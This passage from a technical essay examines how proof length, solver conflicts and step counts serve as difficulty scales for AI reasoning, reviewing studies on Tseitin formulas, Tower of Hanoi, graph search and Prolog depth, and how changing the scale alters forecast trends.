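Verma concludes that clause density doesn't rank the formulas reliably either. Density correctly predicts that the densest formulas, the random ones of density 6, would be hardest for Llama 4 and Mistral, though they were the easiest unsatisfiable formulas for Glucose. But it can't explain a 32-point gap between two families with almost the same density.

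The experiment has some important limitations:

- **Size.** The formulas had only 12 to 30 variables. Up to 24 variables, expanders gave Glucose only about three and a half times as many conflicts as ladders. The 51-fold gap applies to formulas with twice as many variables as the largest ones in this test.
- **Verdicts.** All the Tseitin formulas were unsatisfiable, so a model's accuracy on them is just how often it answered "unsatisfiable". The models didn't have to give a proof.
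- **Models.** All three are mid-range models. Mistral gave no usable answer for 29% of the formulas, which counted as errors. A fourth model, gpt-oss-120b, gave none for 78%, so the main analysis left it out. Including it raises the average gap to only 2.5 points.
- **Planning.** The study has a single author, who can't show that the criteria for the accuracy test predate its results.

### New labels and longer answers

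Renaming the variables and shuffling the clauses of a formula doesn't change the length of its shortest resolution proof, because every step of the old proof has a matching step in the new one. Verma used this to test how much models rely on the way a formula is written. The experiment used the standard pigeonhole formula and 15 scrambled versions for each number of holes from three to seven.

Llama 3.3 judged all five standard formulas correctly but only 7% of the scrambled ones, and its accuracy fell by at least 87 points at every size. Proof length can't explain the drop, because it stayed the same. Llama 4's accuracy rose slightly, from 0% to 7%, but we can learn little from this about whether it depends on labels, because its accuracy on the standard formulas was already too low to fall.

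Another test used satisfiable formulas that resemble the pigeonhole formula, which is unsatisfiable. Llama 3.3 wrongly called 19% of these lookalikes unsatisfiable, compared with 2% of random satisfiable formulas of the same size and density. This suggests that it answered partly by matching the familiar pattern. For Llama 4 the difference was only two percentage points, so the test doesn't establish that models in general do this.

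Verma found no consistent sign that models write more when formulas are harder. Llama 3.3 wrote a median of 555 tokens on expanders and 557 on ladders, and Llama 4 wrote less on expanders.

In one test with a limit of 16,384 tokens, the reasoning model Nemotron 3 Ultra wrote a median of 8,385 tokens on expanders and 9,998 on ladders, the reverse of what proof length would predict. In a second test with larger formulas and twice the token limit, it wrote more on expanders (19,976 tokens against 17,889), but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.17). The second test had only 24 usable answers for each family, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

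Nemotron had the most trouble with the random unsatisfiable formulas. With the lower limit, all 28 of its usable answers reached that limit and only 4% were correct, although these were the easiest unsatisfiable formulas for Glucose. Nemotron got all the satisfiable random formulas right, possibly because a model can stop as soon as it finds a satisfying assignment, while showing that none exists requires ruling out every possible assignment.

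### When models have to write the proof

A correct proof is less likely than a correct verdict to be a lucky guess. In one task from ProofGrid, the benchmark from the previous section, models must write proofs for 300 structured problems. Each step can draw any conclusion that follows from at most five earlier statements, and a SAT solver checks that it follows. Arkoudas and Batzoglou set the limit of five after OpenAI models tried to derive the final conclusion from all the premises in one step.

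The task has 60 problems based on Tseitin formulas and 70 based on *subset cardinality*. A subset cardinality problem uses a graph whose edges each join a left node to a right node. At least half of the edges at each left node must be selected, and at most half at each right node. In one small example, each of the four left nodes must have at least one selected edge, and each of the three right nodes can have at most one. The total must therefore be at least four and at most three, which is a contradiction.

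The formulas the models receive don't mention numbers or graphs, so a model has to rediscover the counting argument or work through the cases. Another 30 problems use a version of the pigeonhole principle in which pigeons stop at resting places before reaching their holes. Five more are about dividing objects into groups of equal size.

Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote correct proofs for 72% of the 300 problems, and GPT-5.2 did so for 53%, ignoring minor syntax errors that the checker could repair. Most of the strongest models did very well on problems about chains of dependencies but much worse on the Tseitin and pigeonhole problems, and none reached 40% on subset cardinality. Problem size doesn't explain the difference, because some of the easier families have larger problems.

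Arkoudas and Batzoglou argue that these problems are hard for models for much the same reason they are hard for resolution. Small groups of formulas look consistent, and the contradiction appears only when one combines many of them.

This is better evidence for a link between resolution and models than any of Verma's results. But the benchmark includes only problems for which an automated prover found a resolution proof of fewer than 300 steps, and most of those proofs have fewer than 150, so the models failed on problems with fairly short resolution proofs. The families also differ in many other ways, and the results don't compare problems with short and long proofs within a family, as the expander and ladder formulas do.

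Some failures had little to do with finding the right argument. For each proof in which one of nine leading models had made a logical error, Arkoudas and Batzoglou took one invalid step and asked the same model about it separately. The model recognized the mistake every time. In another case, GPT-5.2 wrongly claimed that a problem had no proof and gave a supposed counterexample.

A prover's output can also make a problem look harder than it is. For one dependency problem, the prover Vampire produced a proof of depth 12. Four models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all found the same eight-step proof.

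The strongest models in any of these tests are Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, which newer models have since overtaken. No test that controls for size and density seems to have covered the leading models of late 2026. Those models may well do better on these formulas, given how much AI models contributed to Braun's and Conneryd's theorems.

### Why solver hardness might not carry over

The simplest explanation for Verma's result is that the models were mostly guessing, with a preference for one answer. Llama 4 got every satisfiable random formula right and every unsatisfiable one wrong, as if it had always answered "satisfiable". But a fixed preference can't explain why it answered "unsatisfiable" for 53% of the expanders and only 22% of the ladders.

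Surface cues could explain that gap. The ladder's four corners have only two edges each, so about a fifth of its clauses contain two variables instead of three. The variables may also appear in a more regular order. A model might react to these features without working out what the clauses imply, and different models could react in opposite ways. Llama 3.3's collapse on the scrambled pigeonhole formulas shows that how a formula is written can matter a lot.

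The formulas may also have been too small. If models do something like a solver's search, a three- or fourfold difference in conflicts might not affect their accuracy, and ladders should become clearly easier than expanders as the formulas grow. Nemotron's longer answers on large expanders hint at this, although the difference may be chance. But small formulas don't explain why Llama 4 did so much better on expanders.

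The models could instead have been reasoning in a system stronger than resolution, such as one that adds parity equations. The expanders in the accuracy test had roughly 8 to 20 nodes, so such a proof would take only 7 to 19 additions.

A model that used this method should do well on both ladders and expanders, with about the same accuracy on each. The three models got between 18% and 53% right, so they weren't using it reliably.

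The explanation is more plausible for stronger models. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognized more than a dozen of ProofGrid's 70 graph coloring problems from formulas that didn't mention graphs or colors. In one, it found four nodes that were all connected to one another and concluded that three colors couldn't be enough. The length of a resolution proof is a poor guide to how hard a problem is for a model that solves it this way.

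A biased default answer combined with surface cues best fits the results for the three models in the accuracy test. A better experiment could separate the explanations by taking an unsatisfiable Tseitin formula on a connected graph and changing the required parity at one node. This makes the formula satisfiable but leaves the graph, the number of variables, and the number and width of the clauses the same.

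An experimenter could create such pairs for ladders and expanders with 12 to 60 variables, scramble each formula in several ways, and require either a satisfying assignment or a proof that a program can check. The explanations then predict different results:

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Guessing with a bias | Models rarely get both formulas in a pair right, and rarely give a valid assignment or proof |
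| Surface cues | A model's verdict on the same formula changes when the labels and clause order change |
| Formulas too small | Models do better on ladders than on expanders, and the gap grows with size |
| A stronger proof system | Models do well on both graphs, and their proofs combine parity conditions instead of splitting into cases |

More than one of these could be true, and the answer may differ between models. If the gap between ladders and expanders grew with size in every model, resolution proof length would be a reasonable difficulty scale for these formulas. If models did equally well on both, the number of nodes would probably be a better scale.

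Forecasters should run this kind of check on the models and tasks they care about, since a measure that fails for Tseitin formulas might still work for software or ordinary mathematics. They also need to know which tools the models will have. Arkoudas and Batzoglou left plain satisfiability problems out of ProofGrid partly because a model can easily pass them to a SAT solver. If it does, the conflict count again measures much of the work, regardless of what the model could have done alone.

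## What success and failure on longer problems show

The direct way to study length generalization is to train a model on problems up to a certain length and test it on longer ones. Outside researchers can't do this with commercial models because they don't know what was in the training data. Most studies instead generate problems of increasing size and look for the size at which accuracy falls. This shows how large a problem the model can solve, but not whether the problems were longer than those it trained on.

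Both kinds of experiment plot accuracy against the number of steps. A step may be a move in a puzzle, a layer of a search, a level of a deduction or a state of a proof, so step counts from different studies are rarely comparable.

### A constant chance of error

Suppose a model makes an error at each step with probability *e*, whatever happened before, and a single error ruins the answer. Its chance of completing *n* steps is then (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this equal to one half and taking logarithms gives the length at which the model succeeds half the time:

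*n* = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − *e*)

With an error rate of 1%, this is 69 steps. For small error rates the formula is close to 0.69/*e*, so cutting the error rate to 0.5% doubles the length to 138 steps.

If we count every five steps as one, the chance of getting all five right is 0.99<sup>5</sup>, or 95.1%. The error rate per bundle is therefore 4.9%, and the formula gives a score of 14 instead of 69, even though the model can do exactly as much as before. The score also depends on the required success rate. If the model has to succeed 80% of the time instead of 50%, it manages only 22 of the original steps.

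A constant error rate per step can also look like a sudden collapse in accuracy, because many studies double the problem size from one test to the next. With a 1% error rate, accuracy would be 92% at 8 steps, 73% at 32, 28% at 128 and less than 1% at 512. A steep drop between tests therefore doesn't show that the model reasons differently on long problems.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* derives the same formula and then tests its assumptions. In each step of the experiments, a model looked up a word's number in a list and added it to a running total. Most of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models were nearly perfect on the first step when they answered without written reasoning. A model with a constant 99% accuracy per step would complete 15 steps 86% of the time, but even the best of these models, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 steps.

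To find out why, the experimenters edited the record of a model's earlier answers. When they replaced correct answers with wrong ones, the model made more errors later. The largest models were nearly perfect at the 100th step when the whole record was correct but did worse when it contained errors, so the length of the text was not their main problem. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not do worse, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

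In another test, models had to add up many numbers in a single answer. Each model's score was the largest number of steps at which it was right at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 scored 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5's score would mean one error in about 9,800 steps, and Claude's one in about 1,900.

Other rules would change these scores. Counting the lookup and the addition separately would double them. Adding the numbers in pairs, then the pair totals in pairs, and so on, would take only 12 rounds for 2,176 numbers. GPT-5's score therefore measures length, and the depth could be much smaller.

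The formula also leaves out that a model can often correct its own errors and that some problems are easier than others. Suppose the error rate is 0.2% per step on half the problems and 5% on the other half. The model would then solve 45% of 69-step problems, close to the 50% it would solve at a uniform error rate of 1%. It would solve 13% of 690-step problems, compared with 0.1% at the uniform rate. Two models with similar scores at one length can therefore have very different scores at another.

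### Tower of Hanoi

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles of adjustable size. In one, Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A step is one move, and *N* disks need at least 2<sup>*N*</sup> − 1 moves.

The accuracy of the models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Near that point the models also started to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution procedure in the prompt didn't help. The study presented these results as evidence of a fundamental limit on the models' reasoning.

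*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Claude Opus, blamed the design of the experiment. At about ten tokens per move, a full list of moves would not fit into 64,000 tokens beyond 12 or 13 disks. Some models stopped early and wrote that they were keeping the answer short.

Lawsen also pointed out that some instances of another puzzle, River Crossing, had no solution. Pairs of actors and agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a boat with *k* places can get everyone across only if *k* is at least four or there are at most 2*k* − 1 pairs. A boat with three places can therefore get at most five pairs across, but the original experiment included instances with six or more pairs.

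In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the Tower of Hanoi problems with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing problems with six or more pairs. The main pattern remained. Most models already failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 crossings.

Output limits don't explain the failures at eight disks either. An eight-disk solution takes only about 2,550 tokens, and the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) gave models 30,000 tokens for the same puzzle, and none of their answers reached that limit.

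The failures don't fit a constant error rate per move. If half of the attempts at eight disks had gone wrong by move 40, the error rate would be about 1.7% per move. At that rate, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would solve the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, only 58% of the time, but it was nearly perfect on it. It also made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but went wrong before move 50 with 12. Its error rate per move seems to have depended on the size of the whole puzzle.

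The number of moves a puzzle required also didn't predict which puzzles were harder. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve a 31-move Tower of Hanoi but not an 11-move River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger River Crossing problems are rare on the web. They use their complexity measures mainly to compare sizes of the same puzzle.

### A program as a shorter answer

Lawsen also asked models for a program that prints the moves for 15 disks. Several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, wrote correct ones in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. Such a program can be very short:

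```lua
function hanoi(n, from, to, spare)
  if n == 0 then return end
  hanoi(n - 1, from, spare, to)
  print(from .. " to " .. to)
  hanoi(n - 1, spare, to, from)
end

hanoi(15, "A", "C", "B")
```

To move *n* disks in the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves all but the largest out of the way, moves the largest, and then puts the others back on top. This works like a lemma. If a player can move any stack of *n* − 1 disks, they can also move a stack of *n*. Using the lemma once for each disk proves that the puzzle has a solution.

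| Disks | Moves | Tokens to list the moves | Uses of the lemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 5 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 10 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 15 |

Going from 5 disks to 15 multiplies the number of moves by more than a thousand, triples the number of times the lemma is used, and changes only one number in the program.

The short program would not automatically count as a proof under Cook and Reckhow's definition. A checker that has to run it needs time that grows exponentially with the number of disks, while the program hardly gets longer. A proof by induction that the program is correct would solve this problem, since a checker could verify that proof without running the program.

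Writing the program shows that a model can state the procedure, while listing the moves shows whether it can carry the procedure out reliably. Shojaee and colleagues wanted to measure what models can do without tools, and compare them to students solving integrals by hand in an exam. That is reasonable to measure, but someone forecasting what AI systems will accomplish usually needs to know what they can do with a computer.

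### Code and solvers as part of the proof system

If a model can run code, one step of its work can be a call to a program that makes thousands of inferences. The effective proof system then includes everything the program can establish in one call. The model still has to describe the problem correctly, choose a suitable program and interpret the output, but the number of inferences inside the call hardly affects how difficult the problem is for the model.

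*BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) measured how tools affect models' accuracy on hard problems, including Tower of Hanoi, Sudoku and propositional satisfiability. Without tools, accuracy fell by about 17% for GPT-5, 28% for GPT-5-mini and 48% for GPT-5-nano. Smaller models depended more on tools, so a ranking or trend measured with tools may look quite different without them.

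BeyondBench also limits problem sizes so that the answer fits in a model's output. For models that can write 32,000 tokens, it stops at eight disks in Tower of Hanoi, and the limit rises for models with longer outputs. This prevents models from failing only because they run out of room, but a new model may face longer problems simply because it can write more.

### Searching through a graph

For *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025) wanted problems that need many steps but not exponentially many. In their dataset, DeepRD, a model gets a list of one-way connections between numbered nodes and has to find a path from one node to another. Each step follows one connection, which amounts to using "if A then B" once.

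They measured difficulty mainly by *lookahead*. A search begins at the starting node and explores all of its neighbors in the first round, then all of their neighbors in the next, and so on. The lookahead is the number of rounds needed to determine the correct first step. They also varied the number of branches leading out of the starting node.

On the hardest set of an older benchmark, NLGraph, o3-mini scored 99% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 96%. Rameshkumar and colleagues calculated that the average lookahead in that set was at most about 1.8, despite the large number of nodes. In DeepRD, lookahead goes up to 800. Accuracy dropped sharply at a lookahead of about 100 to 200, and at shorter lookaheads when there were more branches. The full o3 model, which they tested at lookaheads of 300 and 512, got 10% of problems right with two branches and none right with more.

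The reasoning models rarely ran out of tokens. The researchers read R1's reasoning in 20 cases where it had wrongly reported no path. In 15 of them, it had overlooked a connection in the list.

A further test used chains, in which each node leads to only one other node. The lookahead of a chain is always one, because there is never a choice. Models still failed on long chains when the connections appeared in random order, but they were nearly perfect when the prompt listed the connections in the order of the path. The proof is the same in both cases, so much of the difficulty must have come from finding the next connection in a long, shuffled list. A count of inferences doesn't include that search.

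Wording also affected accuracy. When the researchers turned the same graphs into sentences such as "if someone is a cat, then they are a mammal", accuracy collapsed at a lookahead of about 16 to 32, even though the models now had to name only the next step, not the whole path.

DeepRD's problems would have different counts under other rules. If a step may join two implications, as in the earlier section on depth, a path of 512 connections has a proof of depth 10 instead of 512. The counts also depend on the direction of search. Suppose eight separate branches of 100 connections each lead out of the start, and one of them ends at the goal. Searching forward one round at a time examines up to 800 connections. Working backward from the goal examines 100 and requires no choices.

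Rameshkumar and colleagues compared their results with a collection of mathematical proofs, half of which had more than about 16 lines. They suggest that the length of these proofs is analogous to lookahead. But a line in a mathematical proof can do far more than one use of "if A then B", so we can't use the comparison to tell which of those proofs are too long for a model. They also changed one line in some of the proofs and asked models to find the error. Accuracy again dropped as the proofs got longer, but the models also reported errors in unmodified proofs.

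### Depth 20 in a Prolog program

In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026) tested eight newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Both date from April 2026, and later models have overtaken them. Prolog is a programming language whose programs consist of facts and rules. A rule might be that an employee may access a system if they have approval and have completed training. Each model had to decide whether a given statement followed from a program.

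A step replaces a goal with the conditions that its rule requires. For example, proving that Alice may access the payroll system requires proving that she has approval and has completed training, and each of these may have conditions of its own. The horizontal axis shows the depth of this process, from 0 to 22.

Beyond depth 10, most models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. Claude Opus 4.7 did about as well as GPT-5.5 up to depth 12 but was near chance at depth 22. GPT-5.5 still got 67% right at depth 20.

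Depth 20 sounds modest, but most rules have several conditions, so the proofs are far longer than they are deep.

| Depth | Rules | Facts | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 26 | 351 |
| 10 | 95 | 268 | 2,543 |
| 20 | 1,820 | 4,855 | 45,870 |
| 22 | 2,424.5 | 6,381 | 62,071 |

These figures are medians. The number of rules grows about 25-fold from depth 10 to depth 22. A proof needs every rule counted, so a typical proof of depth 20 applies at least 1,820 rules.

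Under the independent-error formula, the error rate per step depends heavily on how steps are counted. A model that solved 34% of a set of yes-or-no problems and guessed on the rest would get 67% right. That implies an error rate of 5.3% per step if each of the 20 levels counts as a step, but 0.06% if each of the 1,820 rule applications does. Someone who saw only the first rate would think the model far less reliable than someone who saw only the second.

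Resolution would give another count. It needs two steps to use a rule with two conditions, so the same proof could be deeper than 22. Joining rules before applying them could make the proof shallower, but not below depth 12. A proof of depth 11 can use at most 2,048 premises, and this one needs more than 2,400 rules. A Prolog interpreter handles the whole problem in one call. SWI-Prolog took 0.42 seconds on a typical provable query at depth 22, and its record of the work had about 16,800 entries.

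Deeper problems also came with much longer programs, so Al-Negheimish and colleagues tried to separate the effects of depth and program length. They asked questions of different depths about the same programs, each about 2,600 tokens long. Four open models averaged 86% on questions that required only looking up a fact, compared with 99% when the program was short. Accuracy fell further with depth, to 68% at depth 10. Program length and depth therefore both seem to matter, although the experiment doesn't separate depth from proof length, because deeper questions also need more rule applications in total.

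Many errors came from judging provable statements to be unprovable, which several models did increasingly as the problems grew. DeepSeek-V4-Pro made this error on 97 of the 100 provable statements at depth 22. Models could also give the right answer without identifying why a statement was unprovable. At the same depth, GPT-5.5 correctly judged 84 statements to be unprovable but identified the missing fact in only 34 of those cases.

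### Sudden drops and the choice of scale

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Logical Phase Transitions*, argue that reasoning collapses abruptly once problems pass a critical complexity, as water freezes at a certain temperature. They scored each problem by adding up its logical operators, each with its own weight, adding the number of inference steps, or hops, times another weight, and taking the square root of the total. As the score rose, accuracy stayed fairly stable over some ranges, dropped sharply in others and eventually reached one third, the level of random guessing.

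The critical ranges differed between models, and larger models generally performed better. Written reasoning raised accuracy but did not change where the drop began.

The score predicts accuracy only moderately well, with a correlation of −0.40, which explains about 16% of the variation. The number of hops alone gives −0.37, so counting the operators adds little. Zhang and colleagues tried several transformations of the sum and chose the square root because it gave the strongest correlation. Transforming the sum also stretches or compresses the horizontal axis, which changes how sudden a drop looks, so a steep curve is weak evidence for a phase transition.

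A hop is one inference in the solution that comes with the problem, so a solution with larger inferences would have fewer hops. The rest of the score depends on notation. "Exactly one of A and B" contains one operator if the language has a symbol for it, and five if the language has to spell it out with "and", "or" and "not". Unless the weights offset this difference, the same problem gets a different score in each language.

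### Training on short proofs

To control the training data, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) generated 23 million propositional statements with Lean proofs for *Boule or Baguette?*. They fine-tuned models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families to judge whether a statement is a tautology. Some models learned to write out a proof before answering, and others learned to answer directly. Training covered proofs up to the median length in each family of statements, and the test used longer ones.

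A family of statements is broad if it has many different statements of the same size, and deep if its proofs have many steps. On broad families, models that wrote proofs usually did better. On narrow and deep ones, models that answered directly did better, by up to 50 percentage points on a version of the pigeonhole principle. A common failure on these narrow and deep families was that a model kept writing and never reached an answer.

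A step in this experiment is a new proof state, meaning a new set of goals left to prove. The count includes dead ends, because the proofs come from a search program that tries the rules of natural deduction in a fixed order. A different order could give the same statement a different depth. With cutting planes or new names, the pigeonhole proofs could be much shorter, and models that write proofs might no longer be at a disadvantage.

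A model that answers directly can also be right for reasons unrelated to proof length. In one of the narrow families, the truth of every statement depends on whether a given formula appears in a list. A model that learns to look for the formula can judge statements with longer proofs without doing a longer deduction. Success beyond the training length is therefore better evidence of extended reasoning if the model also has to produce a valid proof. Tong and colleagues checked the written proofs separately and found that some correct answers came with invalid proofs.

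### Which tasks transformers can extend

Theorists have tried to predict which procedures a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, will extend to longer problems. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) measures difficulty by *globality*, which is roughly how many parts of the input one must consider together to learn anything about the answer. Transformers trained from scratch struggle when globality is high.

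For example, a graph might be either one ring of 200 nodes or two rings of 100, with the connections listed in random order. Fewer than 100 connections give no information about which it is. But someone who follows the ring and writes down each node needs only the current node and one connection at each step. The question has high globality but each written step has low globality, so the measure depends on how the steps are written out.

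The paper shows that models given space for intermediate steps still face the barrier if nothing in their training indicates what to write there. Training on fully specified steps can get them past the barrier, but they may generalize poorly to new kinds of input. As a remedy, the paper proposes a format in which the model derives each state from the previous one, so that a long problem consists of the same small task repeated many times.

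Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, proved results about one-layer transformers that track a changing state. A problem consists of a starting state and a list of actions, and each written step gives the state after one more action.

How far a model trained on short problems can extend to longer ones depends on the actions in the task. In some tasks, exactly one action leads from any given state to any other, just as exactly one rotation takes a clock hand from one position to another. Training on short problems of this kind is enough for much longer ones, up to length *d*<sup>*c*</sup>, where *d* is the greatest length the setup allows and *c* is a constant between 0 and 1. In other tasks, many actions produce the same change. If the model tracks one card while someone shuffles five, for example, many different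 shuffles move that card from second place to fourth. On these tasks the model extends only to a fixed multiple of the training length, because it has more trouble focusing on the relevant parts of the text.

This distinction also depends on what the model writes down at each step. If it writes down the order of all five cards, exactly one shuffle leads from any order to any other. Tracking the same shuffles is then the easier kind of task, although the model has to distinguish 120 orders instead of five positions.

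Huang and colleagues also proved that training in stages can overcome the limit. At each stage, the model trains on its own solutions and can then solve problems twice as long. Nine such doublings would take it from length 2 to length 1,024. Counting every five steps as one would change these lengths, but each stage would still double the length the model can solve. The proof covers a very small network on an artificial task, so it doesn't show that commercial models improve in this way.

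Lee, Rush and Vafa (2025), in *Critical Thinking*, asked which kind of difficulty calls for more written reasoning. They described ten tasks as simple machines that move from state to state as they read symbols. For example, a machine that decides whether a string has an odd number of ones needs two states and makes one move per digit. For each model and task, they found the amount of reasoning at which accuracy peaked. On average across models, this amount correlated at 0.80 with the number of moves but only 0.23 with the number of states.

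The number of moves depends on how a step is defined. A machine that reads five symbols at a time makes a fifth as many moves without needing more states.

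## How a trend changes when the difficulty scale changes

Counting every five moves as one doesn't change a doubling time, because it divides every count by five. But move counts in two proof systems can differ by more than a constant factor. Converting a trend from one system to the other can then change the doubling time, or turn exponential growth into much slower or faster growth.

### Converting a trend from one proof system to another

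Suppose that the hardest problems AI models can handle need proofs of length *P* in one system, and that this length doubles every *T* months. After *t* months it is

*P*(*t*) = *P*(0) × 2<sup>*t*/*T*</sup>.

Now suppose that the same problems need proofs of length *Q* = *P*<sup>*k*</sup> in a second system. Raising both sides of the equation to the power *k* gives

*Q*(*t*) = *Q*(0) × 2<sup>*kt*/*T*</sup>.

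If one measure of difficulty doubles every *T* months and a second measure, *Q*, is proportional to its *k*th power, *Q* also grows exponentially but doubles every *T*/*k* months. For the pigeonhole formula with *n* holes, for example, the cutting planes proof uses about *n*<sup>2</sup> divisions, while the length of Cook's proof with new names is proportional to *n*<sup>4</sup>. If the number of divisions doubled every 20 months, the length of Cook's proof would double about every 10.

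A simulation between two systems guarantees only an upper limit on *k*, and the actual exponent may vary from problem to problem. If it varied between 1 and 2, the average doubling time over a long period would be between *T*/2 and *T*, and the trend might speed up and slow down.

The change is more drastic if one length is exponential in the size of the problem and the other is polynomial. Let *P* = 2<sup>*cn*</sup> and *Q* = *n*<sup>*k*</sup>, where *n* is the size. Taking logarithms of the first equation gives

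*cn* = log<sub>2</sub> *P*(0) + *t*/*T*.

So *n* grows by the same amount every month, and *Q* grows only as the *k*th power of time. *Q* doubles when *n* grows by a factor of 2<sup>1/*k*</sup>, so each doubling takes 2<sup>1/*k*</sup> times as long as the one before. If *k* is 2, each doubling takes 41% longer than the last.

In the other direction, an exponential trend in *Q* becomes faster than exponential in *P*. If the number of holes doubled from 7 to 14 and then to 28, the resolution proof given earlier would grow from 2,240 steps to about 975,000 and then to 58 billion. The first doubling makes the proof 435 times longer, and the second makes it about 60,000 times longer.

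### An invented history

The table below shows an invented history in which AI models solve larger and larger pigeonhole formulas. The conflict counts are Verma's real ones, from the section on the pigeonhole principle. The dates are made up so that the number of conflicts models can handle doubles every six months.

| Month | Holes | Conflicts | Divisions in cutting planes | Doubling time of divisions since the previous row |
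|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 7 | 6 | – |
| 13 | 4 | 30 | 12 | 13 months |
| 27 | 5 | 157 | 20 | 19 months |
| 42 | 6 | 888 | 30 | 26 months |
| 60 | 7 | 7,100 | 42 | 37 months |

Going from 7 conflicts to 7,100 takes almost exactly ten doublings, or 60 months. Over the same period, the number of divisions grows from 6 to 42. Its doubling time averages about 21 months but lengthens from 13 to 37. The same progress would therefore look steadily exponential to someone who plotted conflicts, but slower than exponential to someone who plotted divisions.

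Counting every operation in the cutting planes proof, not just the divisions, would give an average doubling time of about 19 months. Whether progress seems to be slowing also depends on whether we look at percentages or absolute numbers. In absolute terms, the rate at which models gain divisions rises over time from about six a year to about eight, while the rate at which they gain holes falls from about one a year to two thirds.

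### When no conversion exists

This assumes that both systems rank the problems in the same order, which is not always true. In Verma's data, a typical Tseitin formula on a 24-node expander took 550 conflicts, while one on a 40-node ladder took 117. But refuting the expander formula takes fewer additions modulo 2 (23 against 39).

Suppose one model can solve only the ladder and another can solve only the expander. The first model ranks higher when difficulty is measured in additions, but the second ranks higher when it is measured in conflicts. Stretching or compressing an axis can't turn one ranking into the other. If the best model one year solved only the ladder and the best model the next year solved only the expander, the change would be progress measured in conflicts but decline measured in additions.

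A forecaster who has only the trend line for such a mixed benchmark therefore can't convert it. They would have to measure each problem again in the new system.

### Error rates, task lengths and the gap between developers

Researchers who ask whether cheap AI models will catch up with expensive ones face a similar problem. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a frontier developer, whose spending on training compute grows exponentially, with a developer on a fixed budget. Better chips and algorithms make both developers' effective compute grow exponentially, but the frontier developer's grows faster.

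Let *M*(*C*) be the score of a model trained with effective compute *C*. Fogelson and colleagues assume that *M* is differentiable and never falls as *C* rises. They call such a metric *meek* if the gap between the two developers eventually vanishes, however different their growth rates are. Formally, for all growth factors *b* > *a* > 1 and every starting amount *C*<sub>0</sub>,

*M*(*b*<sup>*t*</sup>*C*<sub>0</sub>) − *M*(*a*<sup>*t*</sup>*C*<sub>0</sub>) → 0 as *t* → ∞.

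Otherwise the metric is *mighty*. The gap on a mighty metric may grow forever or may settle at a constant size.

Every metric with an upper bound is meek, because both developers' scores rise toward the same limit. An unbounded metric is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log *C*. More precisely, the ratio *M*(*C*)/log log *C* must go to zero. (The theorem also assumes that the slope of *M* plotted against log log *C* eventually only rises or only falls.)

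This boundary can be derived by taking the logarithm of each developer's compute twice. The first logarithm gives *t* log *b* for the frontier developer and *t* log *a* for the other, plus a constant. The difference between them keeps growing, but their ratio approaches log *b*/log *a*. The second logarithm turns that ratio into a difference, so the gap in log log *C* approaches log(log *b*/log *a*). Fogelson and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about 11.4-fold a year for the frontier developer and 3.8-fold for the other, which makes this gap about 0.6 with natural logarithms. An unbounded metric has to grow extremely slowly to be meek, since raising log log *C* by one means going from 10<sup>25</sup> operations to about 10<sup>68</sup>.

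The error rate and the length of task a model can complete are two measures of the same ability, but only the error rate is bounded. If errors are independent, as in the previous section, the length at which a model succeeds half the time is about 0.69 divided by its error rate per step. Suppose two developers start at an error rate of 1%, and one halves it every year while the other halves it every two years.

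| Year | Error rates | Gap in error rate | Steps at 50% success | Gap in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0625% and 0.25% | 0.19 points | 1,109 and 277 | 832 |
| 8 | 0.0039% and 0.0625% | 0.06 points | 17,744 and 1,109 | 16,635 |

The slower developer is catching up by the first measure and falling further behind by the second. Which measure matters depends on how the system is used. An engineer who checks an AI system's code every few hours mainly needs a low error rate within each interval, and will eventually see little difference between the two developers' systems. An engineer who wants to hand over the longest possible task will continue to see a difference between them.

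Fogelson and colleagues did the same with a real trend. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures a system's time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate. METR estimates that the time horizon doubles about every seven months. Fogelson and colleagues used this estimate and assumed that the fixed-budget developer follows the same path at 55% of the speed, starting from GPT-4 in March 2023.

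With their formulas, the frontier developer's lead on one-hour tasks peaks at about 34 percentage points in late 2026 and is below three points in 2033. Over the same years, its lead in time horizon grows from about six hours to about 11,000 hours. They describe these numbers as stylized estimates, not forecasts. The example shows that the gap on a meek metric can widen for years before it closes.

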